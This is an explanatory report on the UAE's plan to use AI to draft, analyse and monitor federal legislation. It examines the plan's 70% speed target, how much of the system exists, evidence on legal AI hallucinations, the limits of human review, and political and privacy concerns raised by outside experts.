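In the recall example, a drafting tool would help write the duty to notify buyers. A compliance tool would check whether a particular seller had sent the notices, and might block the renewal of its trade licence if it had not. Software can check fairly reliably whether a deadline was met or a document is missing, but it would be far less reliable at deciding whether a seller had taken "reasonable care", because that depends on circumstances that a database may not record.

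The two functions also need different safeguards. Several institutions examine a bill before it takes effect, so they can catch an error in an AI-written draft. With automatic enforcement, a business could lose its licence the same day an error occurs. The official descriptions of Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop focus on legislators and do not make clear whether an official must approve each penalty.

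Al Hammadi came closest to addressing this in a speech on 20 November 2026, which Al Bayan reported. She gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She said the applicant should be treated fairly and be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong or biased decision. These protections would also be useful for automatic enforcement, but Al Bayan's report doesn't mention any rule that would give applicants these rights.

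### What the 70% figure means

The plan's best-known figure comes from the Cabinet, which said in April 2025 that the system would accelerate the legislative process by "up to 70 percent". This is a target, not a measured result, and Al Hammadi still described it as a target in November 2026. Some press reports wrongly took it to mean that AI would write 70% of laws.

The official announcements give no baseline for the target of "up to" 70%. To check it, an outsider would need to know how long a federal law takes now, when the clock starts and stops, and whether the figure refers to an average law or the fastest one. In May 2025, the General Secretariat said only that it expected to shorten the cycle "from months to weeks". Because the target is "up to" 70%, a single quick amendment could meet it.

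The 70% figure is ambiguous. If a law normally takes 40 weeks, cutting the time by 70% reduces it to 12 weeks. Making the process 70% faster, so that officials complete 1.7 times as much work in a week, reduces it to about 23.5 weeks. PwC uses the first, more ambitious meaning in *UAE Legal Services*, where it writes that the system "reduces regulatory cycle times by 70%".

A cut of 70% would also require more than fast drafting. The overall saving depends on how much of the total time goes on work that AI can speed up:

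overall saving = share of time spent on AI-assisted work × saving on that work

If research, drafting and evaluation take 24 of the 40 weeks, an AI system that halved the time for this work would shorten the whole process by 30%, and one that did it instantly would shorten it by 60%. The Cabinet, the Federal National Council and the Supreme Council take the remaining 16 weeks. To reach 70%, these bodies would have to spend less time on each bill, or the Office would have to leave their deliberations out of the calculation. Leaving them out would make the target narrower than the one the Cabinet announced, which includes "enactment" in the process to be accelerated.

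Several publications have presented the target as an achievement. PwC lists the system under its past experience and omits the words "up to", but gives no evidence of a measured reduction. In September 2026 Middle East AI News wrote that "early 2025 regulatory intelligence trials" had accelerated drafting by up to 70%. The Cabinet had approved the project only in April 2025, and Al Hammadi still called the figure a target two months after the article appeared. The outlet discloses that it uses AI to help write and edit its articles.

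The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, correctly described the 70% as an expected gain in speed, but it also reported a 50% reduction in costs and a 35% rise in the UAE's gross domestic product by 2030, neither of which appears in the Cabinet's announcement. A 35% rise in GDP would be extraordinary for a whole national AI programme, let alone for a tool that helps officials write laws.

### How much of the system exists

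Official descriptions have changed little since the launch. In May 2025 the General Secretariat said it would design and build the system. In January 2026 Al Hammadi said at Davos that the government was "currently developing" it. In her Dubai Future Week speech on 20 November 2026, she said that development was continuing and that the government hoped to open the system in 2027 to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists.

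She gave no month, and her list does not include the general public or businesses, except perhaps through their lawyers. It is also unclear whether "legislators" includes members of the Federal National Council. If it does, members could use the system to question a ministry's draft. If only the officials who prepare bills have access, the Council will be at a greater disadvantage than it is now.

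The November speech added public opinion to the information the system would use, alongside legislation, court rulings and government services. This could be an improvement in a country where public consultation on bills is not standard. Its value would depend on how officials collect those opinions and whether people know they are contributing to a law.

So far, the visible results are the Office, the white paper and its glossary of terms. PwC also says it has designed the system's architecture, which would combine laws, rulings and procedures in Arabic and English. The official accounts from April 2025 to November 2026 include no example of a law drafted with the system, no pilot results and no names of the AI models involved. Staff may well be testing parts of it privately, but there is no public evidence that it can find real conflicts between laws or predict a law's effects.

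Nearly all of the government's recent overhaul of federal law came before the Cabinet approved the Office, so it cannot be a result of the Office's work. Al Hammadi said in May 2025 that the UAE had updated more than 85% of its laws in five years, and at Davos she put the figure at 90% of federal legislation. She presented the overhaul as a foundation for the new system.

The overhaul also weakens the argument that drafting is too slow, because officials revised most federal legislation in about five years with their existing methods. A drafting tool would shorten a delay like the one over the data protection regulations only if the writing caused it. A faster draft would not help if, for example, officials disagreed about who should supervise private companies.

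Al Hammadi's November speech also covered the government's Regulations Lab, which tests new technologies when existing law blocks them or no rules apply. She said driverless vehicles had begun commercial operation after successful tests through the lab. The lab helps officials decide how to regulate AI products, so its success is not evidence that AI can write good laws.

### AI in the Cabinet's other work

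The government has moved faster with AI tools that advise ministers. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as an advisory member of "all federal, ministerial, and government company boards", but gives no start date and does not name the Cabinet.

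On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet launched another tool, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse the policies and legislation before the Cabinet. They assess financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare proposals with practice abroad and make recommendations based on approved sources. The tool also serves the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews legislation from federal bodies before it reaches the Cabinet. AI could therefore analyse a bill at two stages even if the bill was drafted without it.

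At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its own decisions with the support of agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision. This may matter more for lawmaking than the 32 advisors, because Cabinet decisions include executive regulations. The announcement doesn't specify which decisions the system covers or whether AI will draft their text, and it doesn't mention the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem. AI could therefore influence binding rules through this separate system before the Ecosystem opens to its first users.

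Both tools belong to a wider programme to move half of government work to AI agents within two years. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes the target as 50% of government "sectors, services and operations", which officials could count in many ways. A department might qualify because an agent handles most of its applications, or because it uses one for a single routine task. The Cabinet has since approved a list of services for the first phase, and on 25 November 2026 the government presented FedAI, a platform to support the programme's wider aim of making government faster and more efficient, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

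## What do outside experts make of the lawmaking plan, and how has the government answered?

Academics, lawyers and commentators reacted within days of the Cabinet's announcement in April 2025. The Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) quoted four researchers, whose information came from little more than a short official statement. The government published its safeguards nine months later, and officials have since answered the criticism in general terms.

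### How new the plan is

Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the newspaper that the UAE seemed to want to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator". Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute knew of dozens of smaller uses of AI in legislation, but of no similar plan. Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, thought the most unusual part was the aim of predicting which laws would need to change.

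The UAE would not be the first place to enact a law written by AI. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the council member Ramiro Rosário typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT and had a complete draft ordinance within seconds, according to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026). The ordinance, on replacing water meters, passed unanimously in 2023. In their 2025 essay *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier approve of what Rosário did but say he should have told the council about using ChatGPT before it voted.

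Ohio is a closer comparison. The state began using AI in 2020 to revise all its administrative law, and Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, claims the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. The number of words deleted doesn't show that the remaining rules work better, but Ohio has at least used its tool on real law. The UAE's digital twin also has a precedent in New South Wales, Australia, which has a "Legislation Twin" that puts its laws into one machine-readable system, according to the consultancy Deloitte. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also cites a reported plan by the US Department of Transportation to write regulations with AI.

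None of these projects combines as much as the UAE's plan, under which one office would use court rulings and service data to draft, forecast and monitor law for the whole country. "World first" therefore fairly describes the plan's scope, but not yet anything the government has built.

AI recommendations are one of the main attractions of the UAE's plan, but not everyone who builds such tools wants to include them. *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs to Support and Monitor Legislative Systems* (Colombo, 2024) describes a research platform that helps lawmakers draft bills but deliberately prevents its AI models from offering recommendations or opinions, so that they stay neutral.

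### How reliable AI is at legal work

Straub objected that AI models "continue to hallucinate", meaning that they present false statements as fact. "We can't trust them," he said. The best-known legal example is a citation to a case or an article that doesn't exist. A model can also cite a real provision that doesn't support its claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must not only exist but also apply in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. In the UAE, a tool could easily get the jurisdiction wrong by applying a DIFC definition to an onshore company.

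Straub was talking about the models of early 2025, but courts have continued to find such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 date from 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. The tracker doesn't count filings in which AI caused no trouble, so it can't provide an error rate. In the UAE, a court in ADGM ordered a law firm to pay 282,508 dirhams (about $77,000) after it relied on authorities that didn't exist, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026).

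In a controlled test, Demir gave AI models 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions that cited an earlier case, and asked them to choose the ruling it was cited for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had replaced the correct ruling with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. A drafting tool that made the same error would supply a legal basis for a new rule when none existed.

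The UAE's system would have its own database of law to consult, which should help. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that look up legal texts before they answer. The best made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers about a civil code and in 20% of those about the European Union's data protection regulation. The worst did so in nearly half. The systems had particular trouble with questions that contain a false premise. An official might ask which article exempts small firms from a duty when no article does.

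*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) has more encouraging results for the UAE. Models misstated or invented 67% of the precedents they mentioned but only 15% of the laws, and they made fewer errors when given the text of the law. Legislative drafters work mainly with statutes, so tests on case law probably overstate how often models would make errors in their work.

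All these figures may also be out of date. Demir used mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, and Das and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better. But none of these researchers tested AI on UAE law, and the General Secretariat has published no test results.

Drafting a law also involves deciding what it should do. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had a language model play several characters who debated and drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. The drafts shared a solid core of provisions. Most of the other proposals combined ideas from human constitutions with AI vocabulary, and the agents didn't work through how the new situation would change those ideas.

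Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, had the opposite worry. She told the Financial Times that AI could propose something "really, really weird" that made sense to a machine but not in a human society. The two concerns apply to different parts of the plan. A language model that drafts clauses tends to imitate existing ones. Software that searches for ways to improve a statistic can produce strange results. Asked to reduce complaints about a service, it might recommend making them harder to file. An expert would probably reject that immediately, but might not notice a conventional clause that failed to solve the problem.

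### What human reviewers can catch

The government's main answer to concerns about reliability is that people will make the decisions. Al Hammadi told a panel at Davos that AI could advise but that the human remained "in command", according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026). She also said that the developers were building principles into the model that they could not compromise, including human accountability, transparency and constitutional safeguards. A developer can make a model flag a possible conflict with the constitution, but accountability requires a rule about which official answers for a mistake.

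Human review still works well against many kinds of error. A specialist can quickly find a reference to a missing article, a contradictory definition or a penalty out of line with those for similar offences. People make drafting mistakes too. Sanders and Schneier recall that a single typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down the US health care reforms in 2015.

Reviewers are much less likely to notice what a draft leaves out. If an AI tool considers three ways to regulate a business and writes up one, the reviewer may never think of the other two. People also tend to scrutinize a computer's suggestions too little, which psychologists call automation bias. A polished draft encourages this because it looks already checked.

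The court cases show how easily people skip a check they know they should make. Demir describes one from October 2026 in which a person who had written several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker even includes judges' own orders. The General Secretariat's reviewers should have more expertise than many of these filers, but they will also be under pressure to meet the 70% target.

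Reviewers could use a second AI system to check the first. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Reviewers who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. Demir got better results by accepting a language model's answer only when a different type of model agreed, which halved wrong citations but sent more questions to a person. The Cabinet's AI Advisor could give a similar second opinion on bills if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the drafting tool.

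In *AI & Lawmaking in the UAE*, the lawyers Ismail and Finnerty (2025) suggest a practical safeguard: using AI mainly to find problems in proposed legislation. This is probably the safest place to start, because a mistake by the tool would waste a reviewer's time instead of putting a bad clause into the draft. They also call the Federal Supreme Court a "fail-safe" because it can strike down unconstitutional laws, but this is less reassuring because a constitutional clause can still be unworkable.

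BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025) recommends a written rule requiring human review at every stage, a record of approvals, and regular audits of the models and data with independent oversight. The government has promised that humans will make the decisions at critical points, but its summary of the white paper doesn't mention independent audits.

### Who can contest a draft

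Hesham Elrafei, a solicitor who drafts UAE laws, welcomed the plan as an alternative to a parliamentary model in which laws "get stuck in endless political debates". He called the new approach faster, clearer and "based on solving real problems", according to Scottish Legal News' *United Arab Emirates to use AI to write laws*. McBride also thought the UAE's political system helped, since an autocracy can adopt sweeping digital changes more easily than many democracies.

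Faster lawmaking has benefits. If a badly worded rule stops a harmless business from opening, every month of delay in fixing it costs the owner money. A government that can amend laws quickly can also repair an AI tool's mistakes quickly. But debate is one way lawmakers find out that a rule will hurt people they hadn't considered. The Federal National Council cannot block a bill, and public consultation isn't standard, so outsiders already have few chances to object. A faster process could leave them less time to use those chances.

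Sanders and Schneier are less concerned about hallucination than about powerful people using AI to advance their own interests, which is their main worry. They write that the plan would give the UAE's hereditary rulers new tools to enact and enforce their preferences. They add that politicians often use technology to make a project look objective. For example, a minister could present a political choice as the system's recommendation, and an opponent would then have to dispute the system's output as well as the minister's position.

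The rulers already have the final say over federal law, and AI would make it easier for them to control its details. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make laws more complex, because it can write provisions for thousands of special cases. Some of these provisions could be what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", small loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. For example, a tax exemption might have five neutral-looking conditions that only one company meets. The same technology could help outsiders find such a clause, but only if they can use it. The government lists public bodies, legislators and legal specialists as users for 2027.

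Sanders and Schneier are most hopeful about the promised interactive platforms, where the public could comment on legislation. Al Hammadi has since said that the AI model would help collect feedback on proposed laws. The value of that feedback depends on whether people feel free to criticise. According to a human rights group cited in MEA Tech Watch's *Human Rights Group Warns of AI Surveillance Threats to Privacy* (2025), the UAE's 2021 cybercrime law criminalises online activity that challenges the government, and academics, journalists and activists have gone to prison. An AI system that found few complaints about a law could not determine whether people were satisfied with it or afraid to complain.

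Some of the gaps the system finds may also be deliberate. At the Davos panel, Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, said that regulators should wait for problems to appear before trying to solve them. Joel Kaplan of Meta agreed, though his company would benefit from lighter regulation. Neither was reported as criticising the UAE's system, but their argument applies to any tool that looks for missing rules. The best answer to it is that Al Hammadi also wants the system to identify rules the country could remove.

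Commentators inside the UAE have also raised some of these issues. In the newspaper Al Bayan in September 2026, Nidal Al Tunaiji welcomed AI as a way to find contradictions in legislation and study its likely effects. Al Tunaiji also argued that the use of AI must remain transparent and subject to human oversight, and must respect each institution's constitutional powers.

### Linking court and service data

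Rights groups have paid more attention to the UAE's surveillance systems than to its lawmaking plan. In *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, the European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights objects that police AI in the UAE has no independent audits and no procedure for challenging its errors. The Regulatory Intelligence Office also plans to connect large amounts of government data, but the criticism of police AI isn't evidence about the Office.

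Federal data protection law would offer little help. It gives people a right to object to fully automated decisions, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that it covers only private organisations and excludes government data. The institute also reports that Presight, which helped write the white paper, has agreed to develop AI for Abu Dhabi Police. The two projects may be entirely separate, but a published rule against sharing data between them would be reassuring.

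Lawmakers rarely need to know people's identities, which counts in the plan's favour. To find out whether a licensing rule is too strict, an analyst needs the number of rejected applications and the reasons for rejection, which the Office could collect without names. Al Hammadi lists privacy and data protection among the principles the model must follow, although the official summaries don't explain whether the system will remove identities from court and service records. Automatic compliance is harder to defend on these grounds, because software can't enforce a rule against a business without identifying it.

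### What practising lawyers expect

Lawyers in the UAE have mostly been positive. Ahmad Al Khalil, a partner at Crimson Legal, expects a "cohesive legislative framework" that connects federal and local rules with court decisions and public services (Barakat, 2025, *AI to suggest updates to UAE laws*). BSA Law expects automatic checks to reduce conflicts between laws, and well-documented recommendations to make the process easier to audit. The claim about reducing conflicts is among the more believable ones made for the plan, because a lawyer can check whether two clauses contradict each other, but it depends on the emirates supplying their laws.

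Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects the rules for businesses to change more often, and the authorities to monitor companies more closely and in real time. She advises companies to improve how they manage data and respond to new regulation. Frequent changes could be expensive even if each one improved the law, since a company may have to update its contracts, software and staff training every time. Small shops don't have the compliance departments that large banks use for this work.

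These lawyers have a commercial interest in the subject. Companies pay firms like theirs to explain new rules, and BSA Law recommends in its article that law firms learn to audit algorithms, which would give them another service to sell. Elrafei's work drafting UAE laws also connects him professionally to the process he praised. These interests don't make the lawyers wrong, and they know the current system better than most foreign academics do.

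Independent comment on the 2026 white paper is scarce. The warmest praise in the government's announcement on UAE Legislation came from executives at Presight and PwC, the two companies that helped produce the paper, and both described the project as a global benchmark. Chowdhry's assessment is more useful because her firm did not help write the paper, but she focuses on what businesses should expect rather than whether the system will work. Published responses to the paper from any of the four researchers who commented on the original plan are hard to find.
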